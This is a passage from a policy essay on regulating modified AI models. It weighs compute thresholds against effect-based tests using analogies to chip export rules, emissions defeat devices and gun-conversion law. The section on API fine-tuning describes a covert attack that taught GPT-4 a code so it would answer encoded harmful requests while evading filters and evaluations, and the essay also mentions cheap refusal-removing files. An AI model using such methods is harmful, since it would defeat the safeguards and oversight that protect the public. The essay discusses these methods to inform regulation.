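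Chip sales to China have fallen short of the number licensed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell. The records describe the approved chips as not shipped. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped without explaining why. China had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

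Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips that they could not buy. The Bureau's 2023 rule mentioned reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad, and it required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China. It did not specify whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

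A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million points of total performance, or about 760 chips as powerful as the H800. The rule adds together linked data centres that share computing work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting chips among buildings. It can also apply to installed chips if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese companies. This resembles the problem of a deployed AI model, because the chip stays the same while its use changes.

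The number makes the new restriction fairly predictable, but the older wording has caused trouble. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that the Bureau now says its 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along. An operator who relied on the earlier advice could therefore find that three years of business broke the law. The word "for" in the older wording worked as a standard, and officials decided what it covered after the rentals had taken place.

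### What the chip limits show

The chip limits strongly support the worry that firms will design products around a published number. Nvidia first reduced data exchange, which the Bureau was measuring. When the Bureau switched to measuring computing performance and density, Nvidia reduced those and kept the memory fast. Compute thresholds for AI could similarly push modifiers towards distillation or added tools.

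The limits still had some effect. Chinese buyers got slower connections and then far less raw computing power, and Nvidia bore the cost of making special versions. A company that stays just below a threshold gives up something, and if the threshold measures the danger well, that may be all the government wanted. But in 2023 the Bureau complained that its threshold had left too much training ability unrestricted.

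Revision could also have been faster. The April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip took effect as soon as the government notified the company, because American export law lets officials impose a requirement on a particular company without rewriting the published thresholds. A similar power over AI modifications would help against a company known to be avoiding the rules, but it would remove some of the certainty that makes numerical thresholds attractive. It would also work only if officials wanted to use it, and the administration that restricted the H20 changed its mind within four months.

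Disputes about measurement also continued after the Bureau set numerical limits. In 2023 it received comments pointing out that its original definition allowed several ways of calculating performance, and it rewrote the definition to specify one. Other commenters said that only a small group of experts could understand the rule, and that small firms might refuse lawful business to be safe. The Bureau disagreed that so few people could understand the rule, but it simplified the text.

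Chips differ most from AI models in the number of parties a regulator must reach. Nvidia dominates the chip market, and its chips are made in a few factories and physically shipped across borders, so a single notice to the company stopped lawful sales of the H20 almost at once. Nobody could send such a notice to everyone who fine-tunes open-weight models. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and they expect that governments will have to regulate original developers as well, for example by requiring them to limit what customers can modify. They warn that this could make developers overly restrictive and leave a regulator with no direct remedy when a developer's precautions fail.

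It also takes Nvidia months and a lot of money to redesign a chip, whereas a modifier can split a training run by changing a few settings. Factories could make only a limited number of H20s before that gap closed. Once somebody publishes a modified model, people can copy it without limit, and closing the gap later does not remove the copies. The closest parallel is between renting chips and fine-tuning through an API, since in both cases the owner keeps the equipment and can refuse the customer.

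### Diesel engines that recognised the test

Chip makers changed a product to lower the number that the limit applied to. Some car makers found a way to meet their limit only during testing.

European Union Regulation 715/2007 limited diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions to 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and later to 80 under Euro 6. Nitrogen oxides damage people's lungs, so this limit was tied much more closely to harm than a limit on training compute is. Laboratories tested each car on rollers for about 20 minutes, through a fixed sequence of speeds at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius, and car makers knew every detail of the test in advance.

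In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen, whose software detected when a car was undergoing an American emissions test in a laboratory. It did this using the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, so the scheme had lasted about six years.

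If the limit had applied only to the laboratory result, this might have been avoidance, since the cars did pass the test and the measurements were accurate. But American and European law also banned defeat devices. The EU regulation defines these as any element of design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed in order to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Because the definition describes what a device does instead of listing forbidden programs, it covered software that its drafters had never seen. Volkswagen had also hidden the software from the American authorities, which made its conduct evasion.

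The ban worked in the Volkswagen case as supporters of an anti-avoidance clause for AI would want such a clause to work. It gave little guidance on cases where the maker offered a reason.

### The engine-protection exception

The EU regulation allows a defeat device if it is needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and for the safe operation of the vehicle. The exception has a sensible purpose, but after the Volkswagen scandal, European governments tested other makers' cars and found that many cut back their emission controls in cool weather. The British transport department reported in 2016 that Euro 6 diesels emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, six times the limit. Makers said that cutting back the controls protected engine parts from soot and condensation.

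The manufacturers' argument had some basis. One common emission control sends some of the exhaust gas back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature so that less nitrogen oxide forms. It also leaves deposits that can clog the valve and shorten the engine's life. If "damage" included gradual wear, nearly every manufacturer could justify reducing the emission control, and several national authorities accepted such justifications.

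The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading on 17 December 2020, in case C-693/18, which arose from a French investigation of a car maker. It held that a device that improves emission controls during the approval test is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs on the road. It also held that clogging and ageing do not count as damage or accident, because they are foreseeable results of normal driving. Only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard during driving can justify such a device.

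In July 2022 the Court applied this reading to software that kept the exhaust system fully working only between 15 and 33 degrees and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The laboratory test fell well within those limits, but much European driving did not. The Court added that the exception cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal conditions.

The 2020 judgment came more than 11 years after the Euro 5 limits began to apply to new types of car. In the meantime, carmakers and the authorities that approved their cars decided what counted as "damage". A broad standard had stopped the crude scheme, but an exception in it allowed a more respectable one to continue for longer. Regulators also improved the measurement by requiring new types of car, from September 2017, to pass a test on real roads, which is much harder for software to recognise.

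A law on AI modifications could run into the same difficulty. Suppose it forbade anyone to weaken a model's safeguards except where necessary for reliable operation. A hospital could reasonably say that refusals prevented its model from discussing drug overdoses with doctors, and a less careful company could give the same explanation for removing nearly all of its model's refusals. The exception would be safer if the modifier had to show that a narrower change would not have worked. The Court set a similar condition for engines in 2022, when it asked whether any other technical solution was available at the time of approval.

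Modified AI models differ from cars in other ways. A car maker needs approval before it sells a type of car, and every car of that type should behave alike, so an investigator who tests a few can draw conclusions about millions. Most modified AI models never go through an approval test, so their makers have no such test to cheat. Volkswagen's engineers also had to write instructions telling the car when to change its behaviour, and those instructions were evidence of purpose. Training could teach a model to behave better on questions that resemble a test without anyone intending it, and the weights would contain no readable instruction to do so. A regulator can order makers to recall cars, which have registered owners, but cannot recall copies of published weights.

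### Bump stocks and a mechanical definition

The US Supreme Court decided two gun cases, nine months apart, about products that turn something lawful into something closer to a restricted weapon. The statutory text at issue described a mechanism in the first case and how easily someone could make a change in the second.

Since 1934, federal law has defined a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot per trigger pull. A bump stock replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder with one that lets the gun slide. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. Recoil drives the gun back and releases the trigger, and the forward push then bumps the trigger against the finger again. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds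 a minute.

An earlier ruling influenced the design. In 2006 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) decided that a similar device, which used a spring to push the rifle forward, was a machine gun. Later makers left out the spring and relied on the shooter's arm instead. The ATF told them on more than ten occasions that these versions were lawful, and it estimated that Americans bought between 280,000 and 520,000 of them.

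A gunman with bump stocks killed 58 people at a concert in Las Vegas in October 2017. The ATF then reinterpreted the federal machine-gun ban to cover bump stocks, and from March 2019 owners had to destroy them or hand them in. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, surrendered two and sued.

In *Garland v. Cargill*, the Court ruled six to three for Cargill in June 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas examined the trigger part by part and concluded that each shot is a separate function of the trigger, because the trigger has to reset before every shot, with or without a bump stock. In his view, the gun also doesn't fire automatically, because the shooter must keep pushing it forward. He rejected the argument that this reading made the law useless, because a statute may cover less than its general purpose suggests.

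Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that a rifle with a bump stock is what Congress meant by a machine gun, because the shooter pulls the trigger once and keeps up the pressure while the gun continues to fire. She warned that the majority's reading would help manufacturers get around the law. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the majority about the text but thought the Congress of 1934 would have seen no important difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He pointed out that Congress could now amend the law.

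The bump stock is like the pig in Schauer's restaurant example, which falls within the rule's purpose but not its words. Congress had used a mechanism as a proxy for a high rate of fire, and makers achieved that rate with a different mechanism. The judgment shows that officials cannot count on a court to extend a rule beyond its words to serve its purpose. It also protected people who had relied on official letters, some of whom had come to risk prosecution without doing anything new. Possessing an illegal machine gun can bring ten years in prison, so there is a strong case for holding the government to the words of the law.

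### Parts kits and the word "readily"

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that fires a projectile by an explosion, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so, so it covers some objects before anyone has converted them. Sellers of "ghost guns" tried to avoid the Act by selling kits of unfinished parts for buyers to complete at home, without serial numbers or background checks. Police forces sent about 1,600 such guns to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

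In 2022 the ATF adopted a rule that some gun parts kits are firearms even before they are assembled. The rule listed factors for deciding whether a kit can be converted readily enough, including the time, skill, tools and expense involved. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the rule against a general challenge by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which someone who had never seen it before assembled into a working gun in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The statute names starter guns as weapons even though converting one to fire bullets takes some work, so Congress evidently did not require a finished gun.

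Four justices, including Gorsuch, were in the majority in both cases, which suggests that the different wording mattered and that the results did not simply follow each judge's attitude to guns. But the comparison is imperfect, because Cargill challenged the law's application to his own devices, while opponents of the kit rule had to show that it was unlawful in general, which is much harder.

The drawback of the broader wording is that the judgment does not say which other kits are firearms. A seller whose kit takes a skilled person a day to finish can consult the ATF's list of factors but won't find a clear answer there. The challengers also feared that the same reasoning would make popular semi-automatic rifles count as machine guns, because owners can convert some of them. Gorsuch replied that the machine-gun law has different wording and that the government disclaimed this reading.

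A test of ready conversion could be useful for AI. Before release, the original developer would estimate how much time, money and skill somebody would need to make the model dangerous. OpenAI tried to answer nearly that question in its worst-case experiment on gpt-oss. The test would probably cover more than its drafters wanted, since people can cheaply remove the refusals of most open-weight models. Everyone agrees what converting a gun is meant to produce, and an examiner can check whether it fires, but a law on AI would have to name the dangerous ability and choose a way to test for it.

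The machine-gun statute also counts certain conversion parts as machine guns, even when their owner has no rifle, and AI laws might borrow this feature. The nearest AI equivalent is a small LoRA file that removes a model's refusals and contains none of the original weights. But conversion parts have to be made and sold one at a time, by somebody the police can look for, whereas one person can anonymously publish a LoRA file once and every later user can copy it for free.

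## Who can detect and prove a forbidden change, and what checking costs

A law on modified AI models has little effect unless someone can detect a change and prove what it was. Investigators can test a modified model, but the file does not contain its training history. Whoever ran the training has that history, and they may be a large company with detailed logs or one person with a home computer.

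### What an enforcer has to see

An official applying the one-third threshold has to know how much compute went into the original model, how much the modifier added, and whether the modified model came from the original. If the modifier hands over honest records, the arithmetic takes a few minutes. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that providers must keep records of how they estimated their compute. Without records, the official can only guess, because the number of operations used to produce a model can't be calculated from its finished weights.

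An official applying a test of effect needs the original model, the changed one and a fair comparison of the two. The comparison takes work because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 1% of test questions, and the official wants to know whether the changed model does so 2% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of answers to collect from each model:

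n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful answers. The 7.84 gives the official an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The official needs about 2,300 answers from each model. At two minutes per answer, reading them all takes a reviewer about 154 hours, which costs roughly €6,000 at €40 an hour. Detecting a rise to only 1.5% would take more than three times as many answers. AI graders could read the answers for much less, though somebody would have to check their accuracy.

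A compute rule is easy to apply when the modifier cooperates, but it loses this advantage when an anonymous modifier publishes the changed weights. Anyone can then download the original and changed models and test the effect of the change, even if the modifier has deleted every log. Such a test takes a lot of work, but it needs only the two models.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel model providers to produce much of this evidence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office can escalate from requesting documents to evaluating the model itself, and finally to requiring the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or recall it. Under Article 101 of the Act, a provider that withholds information or access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches its main duties, which is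 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model for compliance only when the documents are insufficient, though the Office may also investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Once an evaluation starts, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything else the provider's own employees can reach. Officials can make the provider switch off logging that would record their tests, which helps keep the test questions secret. In an urgent case with an apparent breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It is also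 building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but has given no details.

These powers are hard to use on firms that modify models because they apply to providers of general-purpose models. A modifier becomes a provider only if its change is large enough, so the AI Office may need a firm's compute records to show that it has the power to demand them. A firm that claims its training run was too small to make it a provider is also claiming that it has no duty to keep the records that could disprove this. The Office would have to start from other evidence, such as the firm's technical announcements or tests of the published model.

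Tips could supply some of that evidence. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the three channels that the Office has opened:

- People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool.
- Companies that build systems on somebody else's model can complain about that model's provider.
- Anyone can use a general complaints tool, but it excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers.

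An engineer could therefore report an employer's undeclared training run. An outside researcher who finds a dangerous modified model on a public website could write to the Office, but none of the three channels was designed for that case.

### Fine-tuning through a company's interface

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the company that owns the model receives the training examples, counts the tokens for billing, and stores the original and modified weights. It can also see what people ask the modified model afterwards. An official could use the billing records to check whether the customer exceeded a compute limit, and could test both models on the same servers if the company has kept the version the customer started from.

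Forbidden changes are hard to detect mainly because a customer can hide the purpose of the training data. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024), who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface. The researchers taught the model a code, using examples that each looked harmless, and the model answered harmful requests written in that code. Neither inspecting the data nor filtering the model's inputs and outputs exposed the attack.

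Ordinary safety evaluations also missed it, because the model still refused the same requests in plain English. A before-and-after test would have found no change unless the tester knew the code. A compute limit would not have helped either, since the run was small. The company could still notice something odd, such as a customer who sends only scrambled text, but it would have to keep watching its customers.

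### Released weights on rented chips

Someone who downloads published weights and modifies them on rented chips leaves less evidence. The chip supplier knows who paid, which chips they used and for how long, but usually not what they used them for. Its invoices therefore give an upper limit on the training compute.

Suppose a customer rents 64 H100 chips for 30 days. Each can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the total cannot exceed about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the customer was modifying the 70-billion-parameter model that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the invoice proves that the change used less than one-third of the original compute. If nobody knows the original compute and the stricter fallback of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP applies, the invoice cannot show whether the customer crossed the threshold. Crossing it would require the chips to have averaged more than about a fifth of their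 top speed on the modification, and the customer might instead have spent the month running finished models. If the customer divides the work between suppliers, each supplier's records also cover only part of it.

For an effect test, the invoice mainly helps an investigator identify whom to ask for the modified model, which the customer may have deleted. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models are directed at the models' providers, so they do not require a chip supplier with relevant information to come forward.

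The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make rented chips much easier to watch. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would submit registers of these chips, with serial numbers where available, update them at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors at the facilities would determine whether the chips were running finished models or training new ones, and would see the code and data for larger training runs in advance.

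The draft also makes breaches easier to prove by presuming that developers who exceed its training limits without authorisation aimed to create superintelligence. An inspector who has established the amount of compute therefore need not prove intent. This presumption is harsh and would be hard to defend if the limits covered ordinary business use.

Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues think that devices built into chips could eventually report the chips' use remotely. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand covert tampering by governments.

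### Chips in private hands

When someone modifies a model on their own chips, no outside supplier has invoices for the computing. The AI Office is unlikely to learn of the change unless the modifier sells or publishes the model, or a colleague reports it.

Scher and colleagues deliberately accept part of this gap. Groups of chips at or below the 16-chip limit could stay outside declared facilities, though governments would make reasonable efforts to track sales and stop owners from linking small groups together. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so they would be much harder to find by monitoring electricity use than a data centre would be.

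The estimate that 16 chips need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP assumes that they run at their theoretical top speed. At a third of that speed they would need about three weeks, but they could still make some important changes. DeepSeek used roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to teach Meta's 70-billion-parameter model to reason. The 16 chips could do that much computation in about six days at full speed, or two and a half weeks at a third of it. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation.

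Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so the largest group of chips that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would fall to 0.6 of one chip after three years. Regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is one of their reasons for restricting research into better training methods as well as training itself.

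| Where the change happens | Evidence for a compute rule | Evidence for a test of effect |
|---|---|---|
| A company's interface | Token counts and billing records | Both models on the company's servers |
| Rented chips, EU powers | Invoices, if the supplier offers them; these give only a ceiling | The original is public; the changed model only if someone publishes or surrenders it |
| Rented chips, MIRI's draft | Declared facilities, code, data and inspectors on site | Copies of the model during and after monitored training |
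| Privately owned chips | Almost none for small groups | The changed model only if someone publishes or surrenders it |

### Kaplow's argument, with numbers

Even where the evidence exists, examining it costs money. Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worth the extra drafting cost only if the conduct it covers is common enough.

In symbols, a rule is cheaper overall when

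N × (aₛ − aᵣ) > wᵣ − wₛ

where N is the number of modifications, aₛ and aᵣ are the costs of applying the standard and the rule to one of them, and wₛ and wᵣ are the costs of writing each. Suppose that a compute rule costs €20 million to research and write, and €50 to apply to each change. A standard costs €2 million to write and €6,000 to apply, the price of the comparison of 4,600 answers. All these figures are illustrative.

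| | Compute rule | Test of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for 1,000 changes | €20 million | €8 million |
| Cost for 3,000 changes | €20 million | €20 million |
| Cost for 300,000 changes | €35 million | €1.8 billion |

The rule becomes cheaper at about 3,000 changes, and the actual number of changes is probably far higher. Hugging Face hosted 900,000 models by early 2025, including both originals and modified versions. If only a third were modified, that is 300,000 changes, and the total will have grown since.

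Enforcers have the same problem with fewer people. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 people at the Office were working on AI safety shortly before its powers took effect. If each worked 1,600 hours a year and spent all of them on 154-hour comparisons, they could test about 400 models a year, or one in 700 of the 300,000. If they instead checked compute files at half an hour each, they could check 128,000. Christoph reports a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would help, but 160 people would still be too few to run the 154-hour comparison on every model.

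Kaplow compares the costs of deciding cases, but a cheap rule can still decide them wrongly. Suppose one modification in 1,000 is dangerous, and the test finds all of these while the compute rule finds none. Testing every modification would then cost about €1.8 billion more than applying the rule and would find 300 dangerous changes, at about €5.9 million each. That would be well worth spending to find a change that helps someone make a biological weapon, but not one that makes a chatbot rude.

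A regulator could reduce the cost by publishing a list of harmless changes. If the list settled 95% of cases at €50 each and only the remaining 15,000 needed testing, the total would be roughly €126 million, including €22 million for writing the list and the standard.

### Making the original developer responsible

A government could also reduce the number of parties it has to watch. It is much easier to inspect the logs of one fine-tuning service, such as Microsoft's, than to visit its thousands of customers. Williams and colleagues list duties that a law could place on the original developer:

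- testing whether likely modifications would make the model dangerous;
- monitoring fine-tuning and withdrawing access from customers who break the conditions;
- blocking large changes, for example those above 10% of the original training compute, or checking them more closely;
- vetting customers before allowing certain changes;
- leaving a safety margin in its risk assessments for changes that customers will probably make.

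Many developers already claim to do some of this voluntarily. A legal duty would extend it to other developers and give modifiers more uniform conditions. Williams and colleagues would add duties for modifiers only if evidence of harm showed that voluntary guidance and duties on original developers had not been enough.

The arrangement relies on a private company to detect forbidden changes, and the company's interests differ from the public's. It may ban useful changes to protect itself, store customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring them, or monitor high-paying customers less closely. Vetting also has limits, because a customer expelled by one developer can go to another unless somebody keeps a central register. And if the law bound only the original developer, that developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was forbidden to do. Williams and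 colleagues suggest holding responsible whichever company has economic control of the work.

Monitoring and vetting do not work once the developer has published a model's weights. A duty on the original developer of such a model can cover only what the developer does before release.

### When a weak duty makes products less safe

A duty on one party can change how much effort the other makes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game between the developer of a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both, and the firms agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then sets the model's level of safety, and the specialist can raise it before the product goes on sale.

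In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. The table gives the outcomes if the firms divide the revenue equally.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
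| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no minimum, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so the developer has to invest if it wants a safer and more valuable product. With a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the developer can invest nothing and rely on the specialist to meet it. The developer's profit rises, the specialist's nearly disappears, and the product is slightly less safe than with no law at all. A minimum of 0.40 lowers safety by a fifth. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version some weak minimum backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

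A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 0.5 cannot backfire in this way. In the example, suitable minimums for both firms double safety and raise both firms' profits. Without the law, neither firm would invest that much, because it could not trust the other to do its part.

The game assumes strict penalties and perfect compliance, so its results may not hold if violations go undetected. If the developer invested nothing and the specialist secretly ignored the minimum, the specialist would add only 0.25, the amount that maximizes its own payoff, and the product would be half as safe as with no law. A developer that expected widespread evasion would have reason to keep investing, so the worst case is one in which developers expect modifiers to comply and they don't.

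In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". The AI Act puts duties on both developers and modifiers, and developers have other reasons to make models safe, including their customers and reputations. The model's result is still a good reason not to regulate modifiers alone.

### Making released weights harder to change

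When nobody can monitor a person modifying a model at home, the developer may still be able to make the modification less effective. Earlier attempts mostly trained a finished model to resist tampering, and attackers usually undid this with a few dozen steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training data so the model would not learn it.

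Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone cause harm. They then attacked the models by training them on the removed material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

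The attack used about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about three and a half hours at top speed, so the experiment does not show how the models would fare against somebody with 16 chips and several weeks. The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a modifier could restore much of the danger without any training by attaching a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge, so it would not prevent changes in behaviour such as the hostility that Betley's team produced with insecure code.

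Still, this is the only defence here that works even if nobody detects the modifier. A regulator could also check it with little effort, by attacking one model before release instead of inspecting thousands of copies afterwards. Compute would be a useful measure in that test, because the developer could state how much further training its model had withstood.

### The records that would settle the dispute

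Supporters of compute limits say that officials can check them, and supporters of standards say that officials can learn to judge effects at a reasonable cost. Enforcement records would test both claims. For each case, a regulator could publish how it learned of the change, what evidence it obtained, whether the firm disputed the amount of compute or the effect, and how many hours the case took. The main practical argument for compute limits would be much weaker if most cases began with whistleblowers or published weights, and compute records proved missing or unreliable. It would be stronger if cases about effects took years while cases about compute closed in weeks.

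The AI Office's first cases may not produce such records. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. Christoph explains that a provider can also offer commitments that the Commission makes binding, similar to a competition-law procedure that ends investigations without a finding of infringement. Orders and commitments may fix problems quickly, but they leave outsiders little evidence of what the Office could have proved.

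The cost of a before-and-after evaluation is easier to measure. Researchers could prepare a few hundred modified models, some with a known harmful change and some without, and give them to evaluators without saying which are which. The researchers would record the price of each evaluation, the share of harmful changes found, and the number of false alarms. If some of the models were fine-tuned with the method Halawi's team used, the test would also show how often evaluators miss a hidden change.

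The result would be a direct input to Kaplow's comparison. Suppose again that 300 of 300,000 changes are dangerous, that each of the 300 does €1 million of damage, and that a compute rule misses them all while testing finds them all. Testing every change would then be worth the money if it cost less than about €1,100 a model. At €6,000 a model, it would be worth the money only if the average damage were above €5.9 million or a list of exemptions first removed most of the harmless changes.
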